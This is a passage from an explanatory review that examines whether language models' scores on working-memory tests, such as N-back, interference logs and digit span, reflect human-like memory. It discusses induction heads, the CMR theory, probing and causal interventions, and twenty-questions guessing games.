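The weak models may have understood the instructions but failed to find the letter two steps back, and written the previous letter because it was easiest to find. The practice sequences don't rule this out, but another experiment makes it less likely. When Hu and Lewis asked the models to list the letters one and two steps back before giving the final answer, even the weak models retrieved the right letter much more often, so the letters were available to them. However, this format also makes the task easier, because the "1 back" letter in one answer is the "2 back" letter in the next. Hu and Lewis regard it as a different task, since people doing N-back don't have time to recite the recent letters each time.

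Drift is harder to separate from memory. Gong and colleagues mention a theory that the limit on human working memory depends more on the ability to keep attention on relevant information despite interference than on storage. If so, losing track of the instructions could itself be a failure of working memory. This is a reasonable argument for calling drift a memory problem, but it doesn't support the claim that GPT-3.5 can hold about three items.

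Hu and Lewis attribute the low scores "at least in part" to misunderstanding. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), a later analysis of model internals, suggests that competition between letters may also contribute.

### The same models on other memory tests

People who do well on one test of working memory tend to do well on others, which is one reason to think the tests measure a common capacity. De Langis and colleagues gave several of these tests to six open models from 2024 and averaged the scores across thirty ways of wording and formatting the instructions. In the operation span test, the model had to remember numbers while checking sums. In the reading span test, it had to remember words while judging whether sentences made sense.

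| Test | Range for the six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| Repeating 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Repeating 50 digits forwards | 99–100% | 0% |

The models' scores roughly resemble people's on N-back but are nothing like them on the digit tests. The same models repeated 50 digits, which they could not have done if their N-back scores reflected a store with room for about three items.

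De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models have a larger working memory capacity than people on most of the tasks. This conclusion has the same weakness as Gong and colleagues'. Repeating 50 digits is a remarkable feat for a person, who can no longer see or hear them, but a model only has to copy them from the prompt.

The same study found that the models did worse than people on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. In people, scores on that test are moderately related to working memory, but the models showed no such relationship. These results give little reason to use a model's memory score to predict its other abilities, as psychologists can with a person's.

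### Failing to pick out the latest value

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) reports a memory-like failure that is harder to attribute to misunderstanding. It studies proactive interference, in which something learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer, such as when a person recalls their old phone number instead of their current one.

In Wang and Sun's main experiment, a model read a list of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", and then had to give the latest value for each. The task resembles finding a patient's latest blood pressure in a hospital log that records 120, then 128, then 125. Each category received between 3 and 400 successive values, and the list mixed updates to different categories at random.

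The tests, which finished in May 2025, covered models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so it dropped about as many percentage points between 10 and 20 updates as between 100 and 200. The largest models declined more slowly, but nearly all the medium-sized ones had fallen to zero accuracy by 400 updates. At first the wrong answers were mostly recent but outdated values from the right category. With more interference, the models increasingly gave much older values or ones that had never appeared.

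More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length the same and changed only the number of categories in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories, but was right less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46.

Wang and Sun also checked whether the models understood the task. When asked, models could correctly say that the answers were at the end of the log, but this didn't help them give the right values. Telling them to forget the earlier values barely helped either, and many of the wrong values they then gave came from just before that instruction. Inserting a fake exchange into the log worked much better. In it, a user asked for the current values and an assistant gave made-up answers, followed by a request to track the remaining updates. With this addition, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates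 as it had on 30 to 45 without it.

#### From interference to working memory capacity

People who resist proactive interference better tend to have a larger working memory capacity. Wang and Sun therefore propose that resistance to interference could measure this capacity in models too. In their conclusion, they present this proposal as a finding, writing that a model's resistance "directly reflects its underlying working-memory capacity".

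The evidence doesn't justify inferring the models' capacity from their resistance to interference. Psychologists measured the two separately in people and found them related, but Wang and Sun measured only resistance to interference in the models. The latest values were also still in the prompt, so the models had failed to select them rather than lost them.

Wang and Sun could reply that working memory includes selecting and controlling information as well as storing it, and they say their test measures more than storage. This makes "working memory" a more reasonable name for what they tested. But they also describe more updates, more categories and longer values as using up the same limited resource. The straight-line decline doesn't show that such a resource exists.

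A small calculation with attention weights illustrates why. Suppose the latest value of a category always gets an attention score 4 points higher than each outdated value. With $N$ values in total, its share of the attention is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)e^{-4}}$$

The latest value gets about 96% of the attention weight when there are 3 values, 53% when there are 50 and 12% when there are 400. The middle of this curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of the number of values. The weight falls only because more values share the attention, so a decline like the one Wang and Sun found can occur without a limited store. This doesn't explain their results, because attention weights aren't the same as accuracy and real models have many heads and layers.

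The shape of the decline also depends on the order of the updates. When all the updates to one category came before those to the next, accuracy stayed high up to a certain number of updates and then suddenly fell almost to zero. Wang and Sun interpret this drop as a hard capacity limit. But according to the notes to their dataset, *pi-llm*, random mixing often helps models because it usually puts the final updates near the end of the text. So the location of the answers may explain some of the difference between the two orders.

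#### One capacity or several

If a single capacity were responsible, models that are good at ignoring old values should also be good at ignoring new ones. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested this on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used logs like Wang and Sun's, but asked for either the latest value or the first. With 300 values per category, the models got the first value right 25% of the time on average and the latest 3%.

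The correlation between the two abilities was weak, at 0.21. OpenAI's o1 ranked first of the 39 models at giving first values and 35th at giving latest values. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against a single capacity. The correlation could be as high as 0.49 within the margin of error, and some models scored so close to perfect on first values that the test could hardly distinguish them.

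In repeated runs with 200 or more values per category, accuracy on the latest value tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, depending on the random sequence. A fixed capacity doesn't explain this variation well.

Chattaraj and Raj also go beyond their evidence when they propose that models have two memory processes resembling the consolidation and retrieval of memories in people. Consolidation is the process by which a new memory becomes stable. Their experiment measured only answers, so it can't show that anything similar happens inside a model.

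Interference may affect newer models much less. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a long conversation contains several versions of the same request, and the model must return the response to a particular one. The programmer Simon Willison reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on conversations of up to a million. Eight competing items are far fewer than 400, so these scores don't show that the problem Wang and Sun found has gone. But the evidence for their claim that limited resistance to interference is inherent to transformers comes from models available by May 2025.

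### Making models forget as people do

Some researchers want models that forget, for example to test a lesson on simulated students. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Under ordinary instructions, most of the models did nearly perfectly on most of the tests. All nine could repeat 20 digits, whereas people averaged 6.88. After reading a passage, people answered about seven in ten factual questions correctly, while the models got nearly all of them right.

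The paper describes the models as near-perfect on all ten tests, but in its detailed results for N-back, Llama 3.3 70B scored 31.5% and an instruction-following version of Qwen3 30B scored zero. On the same test, people scored 86.6%, GPT-5.4 93.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 97.6%.

Poor memory is unlikely to explain Qwen3's score of zero. Each answer was "same" or "different", so even a model that remembered nothing could get some right by guessing. Qwen3 was more likely giving its answers in the wrong form or doing something other than the task. Llama's score rose to 69.6% when the instructions included a request to imitate a person and a reminder that people have limited memory. Such a reminder shouldn't improve memory, so Llama's original score probably reflected a problem with the instructions.

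#### What it took to lower the scores

Telling the models to imitate a person had almost no effect on their digit spans. Adding a reminder about limited memory reduced the span of one reasoning model, Qwen3 30B Thinking, from 20 digits to 4.3, but five of the nine models still repeated all 20.

Wang and colleagues then built a system called the Compactor. The model reads the material and writes notes in a store with four slots, a limit based on the estimate that people can hold about four chunks. The software then removes the original material, and the model has to answer from the notes alone. This reduced the digit spans of five models to between seven and nine, much closer to the human average.

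But each slot could hold text of any length, so the four slots alone didn't impose a human limit. The instructions told the model to put only one to three items in each slot, which would allow at most 12 digits, yet GPT-5.4 managed 19 and Claude Opus 4.6 all 20. The system produced human-like spans only in models that wrote suitably short notes.

The models' mistakes still differed from people's even when their scores became more humanlike. When people got a sequence wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time. For models reminded of human limits, the figure was 87%, because they often gave the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Models using the Compactor tended to leave off the end. After one wrong digit, people also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the reminded models and 94% for those using the Compactor.

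Wang and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 five people's results on a test before it took the same test. This made its scores more human-like, but showing it results from a different working memory test did not. The model seems to have learned what human results on one particular test look like, because examples that led it to simulate a general memory limit should have affected its scores on both tests.

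### What a score means when the items stay visible

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this standard to tests of language models. A test can be valid for people but not for models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against assuming that a model that gives human-like answers has a human trait, or that the trait works as it does in people.

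A person doing 10-back with all the letters left on the screen could count back ten places each time. Any mistakes would come from miscounting, losing their place or misreading the instructions, so their score wouldn't measure memory capacity. A transformer with the whole sequence in its context is in a similar position. Its score can still show, for example, whether it follows instructions consistently and selects the right item from many similar ones.

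*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives models the history of their earlier choices in a test of spatial working memory. The paper acknowledges that models therefore don't have to maintain the information, only select it, update it and act on it.

If models lack the human limit, they may also lack the effect of N in an N-back task. In June 2026, *M$^3$Eval* tested models on a video version of the task. GPT-5.4 did best among the models but worse than people. People did worse as N increased. The models did not, but they did much worse as the number of different scenes or actions increased. A model's low score on this test therefore can't mean that it had run out of room for the last N items.

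Another limit is how much a model can work out before it answers. In *WMIP* (2026), Hou, Jiang and colleagues gave 18 models problems such as how many points Leo has if he starts with 15, receives 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3. On problems with three to seven updates, the models were right 31.7% of the time when they had to reply with only a number, and 88.0% when they could write out their steps. Writing out the steps raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 14 out of 60 to 60, and GPT-5.2's from 56 to 60. Some of the low scores were due to answers that ran past the length limit.

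According to the prompt, the models could not refer back to the starting points, but the whole problem remained in their context. Writing out the steps also adds each running total to the context, so the model no longer has to work out all the changes before it starts to answer. Hou and colleagues therefore say that working memory inspired their test, but do not claim that the test is equivalent to a human one.

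A model's training can also greatly change its score. *CheeseBench* (2026) gave models a version of the radial arm maze, in which a rat has to remember which arms it has already visited. The best open-weight model succeeded in 10% of trials. In results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 90% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 100%, though with only ten trials for each way of presenting the maze. The paper concludes that the earlier failures did not come from a limit built into transformers, since sufficiently capable models with further training could overcome them.

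## Looking inside models for the cause of memory errors

A model and a person can make the same mistake for different reasons. If both answer "match" to the wrong letter in an N-back test, their scores don't show whether the same process caused both errors. Researchers can record every number a language model computes, change some of them and run it again, which they can't do with a person. Studies of how models repeat lists and why they fail N-back tests have used this method to argue that models and people share a memory mechanism.

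### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains the list "county, muscle, vapor" and, some way further on, "county, muscle" again. Many transformers predict "vapor" partly through induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and promote whatever came after it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers do this together:

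1. At each position, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. The vector at "vapor" therefore also carries the information that "muscle" came just before it.
2. When the model reaches the second "muscle", the induction head in a later layer forms a query from it. The key at "vapor" matches this query because of what the earlier head added.
3. The induction head copies the value from "vapor" to the current position, which makes "vapor" a more probable next token.

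The procedure works for any tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training, so it is very different from Block's table of stored texts. It also needs two layers. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. During a short period early on, induction heads appeared and the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text. The researchers measured this by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. When they changed the architecture to shift when the heads could form, the improvement shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the benefit of earlier text. Unlike Armeni and colleagues' scrambling of GPT-2's attention, this work connects the behaviour to particular parts of the model,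 but for large models the evidence was mostly correlational.

Later work narrowed the claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) gave 12 models ten examples of a task in the prompt and tested them on a new case. Success depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, rather than on induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the main function-vector heads hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. But on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more in all except the smallest models. Researchers had used "in-context learning" for both measures. Some heads also behave partly like both types, so earlier experiments probably credited induction heads with effects that depended on function vectors.

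Induction heads are therefore a good explanation of how models repeat a sequence, but a much less complete explanation of how they use context in general. Even completing the sentence about Paul's guitar takes more than the simplest kind of induction head, which matches only the current token. The last token of "Paul has a" is "a", which came before both "guitar" and "bike" earlier in the text, so such a head could not choose between them.

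### A likeness to a theory of human recall

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then say them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to next recall a word that was near it in the list, more often one after it than one before it. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential theory, explains this with a context that changes gradually as the person studies the list. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) argue that induction heads resemble CMR in both behaviour and mechanism.

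CMR represents the context after word $i$ as a vector $t_i$:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is the new word's input to the context, $\beta$ is how strongly that input changes the context, and $\rho$ shrinks the old context so that the vector's length stays the same. If $\beta$ is 0.7 and every word's input is entirely new, "muscle" has a weight of 0.70 in the context immediately after it, 0.50 one word later and 0.36 two words later.

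In the theory, memory also stores links between each word and the context in which it appeared. Recalling "muscle" brings back its old context, which resembles the contexts of its neighbours in the list, so those neighbours are likely to be recalled next. Words after "muscle" have an advantage over words before it because their contexts contain a trace of it. If $\beta$ is 1, each context contains only the latest word, and the theory predicts recall in exactly the original order.

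Ji-An and colleagues compare CMR with a second type of induction circuit, which first finds the position of the earlier copy and then looks for the token that came after it.

| Step | Induction circuit | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earlier occurrence | A head matches the current token with its earlier copy | A stored link matches the current word with its earlier occurrence |
| Retrieve where it was | The head copies the position of the earlier token | The link brings back the context of the earlier word |
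| Look for what came next | A second head uses the position as its query | The updated context serves as the cue |
| Produce a word | The second head copies the next token | A second set of links gives words studied in similar contexts |

The similarity extends to the equations. CMR stores its links in a matrix $M$, to which each studied word adds the product of its own vector $f_i$ and the context before it. Looking up a new word $f_k$ then gives

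$$M f_k = \sum_{i<k} (f_i \cdot f_k)\, t_{i-1}$$

This is a sum of past contexts, each weighted by how similar its word is to the current word. It has the same form as attention without the softmax, with $f_k$ as the query, the earlier words as keys and their contexts as values.

The matching equations show that CMR, a theory of human memory, and a suitably built two-layer transformer can carry out versions of the same procedure. They don't show that brains use the procedure, because CMR is itself a hypothesis, based mostly on people's behaviour. They also don't show that GPT-2 uses it. CMR builds each context from the previous one, whereas a transformer receives the positions of all its tokens at the start and processes the tokens in parallel. The circuit in the table is also only one of two known types, and the other, which Olsson and colleagues describe, matches CMR less closely.

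Ji-An and colleagues fitted CMR to the attention scores of individual heads in trained models, adjusting four parameters for each head. In 12 models, the average error for the 20 strongest induction heads was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters. CMR therefore describes these heads' attention well. But it also fitted some heads that aren't usually considered induction heads, including one that attended mainly to the earlier copy of the current token. Because CMR fits such different heads, a good fit is less likely to identify one particular mechanism.

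In most of the models, removing the 10% of attention heads that best fitted CMR impaired the use of earlier text more than removing random heads did. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of those heads might be responsible, and that the remaining heads can partly compensate for the missing ones. They also leave open whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

#### What models predict after a repeated word

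Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested whether models' predictions show the human pattern too. After recalling a word in free recall, people are most likely to continue with the next word in the list, then the previous one, then the words two places away. The researchers gave eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle, and averaged the results over 5,000 shuffled orders. Five models strongly favoured the next word in the list and gave nearly all the others about the same low probability. The two Llama models showed hardly any preference, and one version of Mistral most often predicted the repeated word itself.

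Disabling 100 induction heads in the instruction-following version of Mistral lowered the probability of the next word from about 4% to 1.4%. Disabling 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%. In another test, the models had to copy a list of 14 letters after seeing worked examples. Llama's chance of continuing with the correct letter fell from 98% to 28% without 50 of its induction heads, but only to 90% without 50 random heads. Llama did badly with 100 heads of either type disabled, so only the smaller removals are informative. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also found that disabling induction heads often made models worse at retrieving one particular episode from several in the prompt.

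Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the narrow preference for the next word is specific to transformers and not simply a reproduction of human memory. This may be compatible with the earlier finding of human-like heads, because the two papers measured different things. Ji-An and colleagues fitted attention scores before softmax exaggerated the differences between them. A head could therefore give a human-like range of scores to a word's neighbours while the model predicted almost nothing except the next word.

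### Two explanations for N-back errors

Suppose the letters in a 2-back test are R, T, K, R. The correct answer to the last R is "different", because the letter two steps back is T. But a person may answer "match" because there is another R three steps back. Psychologists call that earlier R a lure, which is a letter that is the same as the current one but a nearby, wrong number of steps back, such as N−1 or N+1 instead of N. Someone who falls for a lure has remembered the letter but confused its position.

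In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (October 2026), Dongyu Gong, who also led the 2024 study of ChatGPT, looked for the cause of these errors in 15 models. They came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The prompt included three solved sequences and the correct answers to all earlier letters, so the models couldn't drift into a different task by copying their own mistakes. Performance is again given as sensitivity, or $d'$, where 0 is chance.

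The median $d'$ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. In the 2-back test, the median model answered "match" to 79% of lures that were one step off but to only 4% of other non-matches. Most models were doing the right task, since a distance other than N fit their answers better in only 14 of 90 cases, all from small models at 4-back or above.

There are two explanations for why a model might mistake the R three steps back for the target even though all the letters are still in its context. The imprecise-attention account is that the model can't focus sharply enough on T, so some of its attention goes to the R next to it and the model reads an R. Gong and Zhang (2024) proposed this in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* after training small transformers on N-back. The interference account is that attention reaches the right letter,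 but information about the other letters gets mixed in and corrupts the decision.

In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (titled *In-context superposition* in its conference version), Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) had already argued that interference causes memory errors. The models they studied represented several items in an entangled way and had to suppress the irrelevant ones, rather than copying the relevant item directly. Reducing information about the letters inside the models improved performance. The models' errors also favoured recent items. But imprecise attention would also produce such errors, and Gong points out that attention averaged over all trials can't show where a model attended on the trials it got wrong.

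The accounts make opposite predictions about those trials:

- If attention is imprecise, it should be in the wrong place when the model makes a mistake, and sharpening it should help.
- If interference is the problem, attention should be in the right place even on mistakes, the information needed for the right answer should be present, and removing the competing letters should help much more than sharpening attention.

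### Where attention goes on errors

To find the attention heads that matter for N-back, Gong used pairs of sequences that differed only in the letter N steps back, which changed the correct answer. Copying one head's output from the first run into the second showed how much of the difference between the runs depended on that head. At 2-back, the most important head accounted for 16% to 73% of the difference, depending on the model. Gong then examined where each model's five most important heads attended.

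Most misses, where the model fails to report a real match, fit the interference account. In the median model, the heads attended elsewhere on only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. On the other misses, the heads attended to the right letter. In some of these, their output still indicated the wrong answer. In the rest, it indicated the right answer, but later layers lost it.

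The criterion for attending to the right letter was fairly lenient, since the letter only had to get at least as much attention as each of its neighbors. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, was also an exception to the medians, with attention elsewhere on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Larger models seem to spread the task over more heads, so examining five heads may reveal less about the whole model. Still, this part of the evidence for interference is weakest in the model closest to current ones.

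On 91 to 96% of lure errors, by contrast, a letter next to the right one, usually the lure, received more attention than the right letter did. Gong explains this by saying that the heads respond to the identity of the current letter, though at first sight the imprecise-attention account predicts the same pattern. If the current letter is R, the heads attend to an earlier R, which on a lure trial is at the wrong distance. On this explanation, the model errs by counting that R as a match without using its position.

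This explanation is plausible because the heads usually attend elsewhere when there is no match. On non-matches that the models answered correctly, the heads attended to the letter N steps back only about 25% of the time. But the explanation works only if the model has information about the position of the other R.

#### Reading the position of the matching letter

Gong tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity. The probe learned to distinguish matches from lures using the vector at the current letter. Its score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen match above a randomly chosen lure, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1.

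| | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The information was present even when the models answered wrongly. In the median model, the probe correctly identified 95% of the lures that had fooled the model at 2-back, and 86% at 3-back. In the GPT-2 family, it identified only 53 to 69% of these lures at 3-back. The probe did no better than chance on the input to the first layer, which contains only the current letter, so the model's layers must have computed the relationship with earlier letters.

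### Why a model may not use readable information

The probe result is not surprising, because there is no reason to expect a model to use everything that a probe can find. Researchers train the probe to find a pattern that predicts the correct answers, but the model's later layers have fixed weights that may not respond to that pattern. Suppose the vector at some position were two numbers, 3 and 7, and the later layers used only the first. A probe could read the 7, but changing it to 0 would not change the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, explains that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model's decision depends on it.

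Experiments confirm that a probe can rely on internal activity that has little effect on a model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B. They split this activity into thousands of components. Removing components that were important to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number that were important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

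*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied Pythia models at eight stages of training. From an early stage, a probe could read the correct answer almost perfectly from the models' internal activity. But pushing that activity in the direction the probe used had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and stage. The models may still have used the information by reading it from a different direction.

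Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. Replacing the middle-layer activity at the objects' positions changed the models' count, even though probes could recover little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately, but replacing the activity did not change the answer.

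*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) used probes to show that models often encode where in a long text the needed information is but still fail to answer correctly. The paper calls this "know but don't tell", which is misleading if it suggests that the model is aware of the answer and withholds it. The probe shows only that one part of the computation contains information that the answer doesn't reflect.

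### Removing competing letters

Gong therefore changed the models' internal activity. The table gives the median change in $d'$. All rows cover 2-back, 3-back and 4-back, except the last, which excludes 4-back.

| Intervention | Change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Disable the ten most important heads | −0.93 |
| Disable ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Sharpen attention in the top three heads | +0.05 |
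| Remove half the information about which letters the competitors are | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the activity of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the information about the correct earlier letter | −1.54 |

Sharpening means dividing the attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax step. In the earlier calculation with scores of 4, 1 and 1, dividing by 0.67 raises the largest weight from 0.91 to 0.98. To remove information about competing letters, Gong found the directions in which the models' average activity differs between letters, then halved each earlier letter's component in those directions, except for the letter N steps back. The intervention did not change information about position.

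Removing competitors helped in 42 of 43 cases. At 2-back and 3-back, the median false alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate barely changed (81% to 83%). With these rates, $d'$ would rise from about 1.6 to 2.3. Qwen2.5-14B's 3-back $d'$ rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above its normal 2-back score of 2.42. When Gong repeated Xiong and colleagues' simpler intervention, which removes a single direction, the median gain was only 0.11.

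Gong explains the large difference with a formula for $d'$, which can be written in simplified form as

$$d' = \frac{S + B}{\sqrt{D^2 + Z^2}}$$

$S$ is the difference between matches and non-matches without competition, and $B$ is the shift that competitors cause. $B$ is negative because lures make non-matches look like matches. $D$ is the random variation due to competitors, and $Z$ is all other variation. If $S$ is 2, $B$ is −0.5, $D$ is 1 and $Z$ is 0.5, $d'$ is 1.34. Halving the competitors' contribution halves both $B$ and $D$, which raises $d'$ to 2.47. Sharpening a few heads can remove only the small part of the competition that enters through them, while many other heads still contribute.

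The formula predicts that removing all the competing information would help most, with $d'$ reaching 4 in this example. But in the real models, removing all of it helped less than removing half.

#### How well the interventions separate the accounts

These experiments are good evidence that competing letters cause many of the errors, which the probe alone could not have shown. They are weaker evidence for choosing between the two accounts, because if attention lands on the wrong R, blurring that R should help even if misplaced attention was the original problem. Blurring the other letters also leaves the correct one clearest, which may itself draw attention to it. Gong notes that the intervention requires knowing the correct letter in advance, so it is useful for testing causes but not as a practical improvement.

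Sharpening attention helped very little, which is evidence against the idea that attention is just too spread out. But sharpening can't correct attention that already favours the wrong letter. On lure errors, where the lure usually receives the most attention, it would tend to increase the lure's influence. The evidence therefore supports the interference account well for most misses. For lure errors, it better supports the broader claim that the models attend to a letter at the wrong distance and then fail to use information that could have corrected the mistake.

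### Similar declines with different causes

The transformer design itself doesn't cause the limit. Gong, and separately Xiong and colleagues, trained two-layer transformers that solved N-back without the usual decline. One layer can copy the letter from N steps earlier into the current position, and the next can compare the two letters. The 15 pretrained models had 6 to 48 layers, enough to do this, but they evidently hadn't learned to do it reliably from training on ordinary text.

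Imprecise attention can still cause errors in simpler networks. The $d'$ of Gong's one-layer transformers fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back. But how sharply a network distinguished neighbouring positions did not predict its score, so poor focus alone did not explain the decline.

Gong also trained LSTMs, which have to keep the letters in a state of fixed size. An LSTM with 512 numbers in its state had a $d'$ of at least 7.9 at every distance. With 32 numbers, $d'$ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N increased. The architecture was the same, so the obvious explanation is a shortage of storage. The pretrained transformers' scores declined similarly, although every letter was still available to them. A decline with N can therefore come from too little storage in one system and a failure to use available information in another, so N-back scores alone are not enough to infer a shared mechanism.

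Gong's results come from one task with random letters and from models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they may not explain mistakes in newer, much larger models. Wang and Sun found a decline that looked like interference in models with more than 600 billion parameters, but they used a different task and did not examine the models' internal activity. The same mechanism might cause both results, but similar results on two tasks are no better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar results in people and machines.

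### The comparison with people

Gong calls interference at readout a "shared mechanism" among the 15 models and says it resembles interference accounts of human working memory. The claim about the models is better supported, because they come from three families with different training data and removing competing letters helped in all of them. The heads involved differ, so the models share a type of failure rather than a particular circuit.

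Models resemble people as described by a theory of human memory, and other theories explain the limits of human memory differently. The resemblance is also abstract, in that both have several items available and the wrong ones influence the answer. One sign of this abstractness is that two different explanations of model errors draw on executive attention theory, which holds that human working memory depends on keeping attention on relevant items despite interference. Gong and Zhang used the theory in 2024 to motivate the imprecise-attention account, and Gong's 2026 paper cites a statement of it in support of interference. Because the theory fits both explanations, it can't show that people and models share one of them.

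People and models may fall for lures for different reasons. *Control of interference during working memory updating* (Szmalec, Verbruggen and colleagues, 2011) found in four N-back experiments with people that constant updating prevents strong binding, or linking, of items in working memory to their context. If weak binding is why people fall for lures, their information about position may be poor from the start. In most of Gong's models, the information about position was nearly perfect in the middle layers, but the decision failed to use it.

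The direction of interference can differ too. Chattaraj and Raj report that their models recalled first values better than the latest ones, which they describe as the opposite of human memory. The N-back errors that Xiong and colleagues studied favoured recent items, as people's errors do. A mechanism meant to explain both results would need to account for this change in direction.

Xiong and colleagues more cautiously suggest that people and models may share the computational challenge of selecting the relevant item despite interference from others. In Marr's terms, this is a similarity in the problem rather than the algorithm. Their conclusion is reasonable, because two systems can face the same problem and fail at it in similar ways without solving it by the same steps.

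Showing that people and language models share an algorithm would require similar evidence from people, which researchers cannot yet get. According to Salehjahromi and colleagues, researchers have recorded individual human neurons that become active again just before a person reports a memory. But electrical stimulation in people usually affects much broader circuits, and nobody has yet selectively manipulated one identified memory state in a person, so there is no human equivalent of halving the influence of every letter except the right one. Researchers can manipulate memory states more precisely in rodents, but rodents can't perform such complex tasks or say what they remember.

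Salehjahromi and colleagues propose using models as a source of hypotheses about people instead of as evidence about them. For example, an outdated answer might remain detectable inside a model after the correct one becomes dominant. Researchers could then look for the same sequence in recordings from people updating a memory, and test whether people who show the change late make more mistakes.

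## Tests in which the remembered item is never written down

In an N-back test, the letter a model needs appears earlier in its text. If a model is instead asked to think of an object without naming it, the object appears nowhere in the conversation, so the model can't answer questions about it by looking back. Several researchers have therefore used guessing games to test whether a model can hold something in mind.

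*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how a chatbot can play twenty questions without having chosen an object. A person asks the chatbot to think of an object, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. Suppose the possible objects are a guitar, a spoon, a bicycle and a cat. If the chatbot says that the object isn't an animal and that nobody can ride it, the guitar and the spoon are left. When the person asks whether it makes music, either answer fits the earlier ones, so the chatbot still hasn't had to choose an object before answering.

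Shanahan and colleagues say that the remaining objects exist "in superposition", though they don't claim that the model represents them all internally. They suggest a simple check for chatbots that let users regenerate an answer. The person gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot says it was a guitar. If the person regenerates that answer from the same conversation, the chatbot may say it was a spoon. The researchers argue that this couldn't happen if the chatbot had thought of an object at the start.

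The check is convincing if the answers vary widely. A single different answer is weaker evidence, because software usually picks tokens partly at random. A model that gave "guitar" a probability of 95% would still name something else one time in twenty. A chatbot that says "guitar" every time may simply tend to name a guitar whenever it is asked for an object.

Consistent answers don't show that a model had chosen an item. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose a noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 questions about it. Three Gemini 2.0 models avoided contradicting themselves in 82.5% to 95.5% of games. Since the list and the earlier answers were in the context, a model could have avoided contradictions by checking which nouns still fit those answers.

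### Probabilities that should add up to one

Huang and colleagues, who reject N-back tests because the letters stay in the context, tried to avoid this problem by using only information that is never in the input. In their first test, they told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then asked whether it was a particular number, such as 4, and ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. An honest player who has chosen a number says yes only when the question names it. Different games may have different numbers, but each game has exactly one, so the probabilities of a yes must add up to one:

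$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{asked about } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{chosen number} = i) = 1$$

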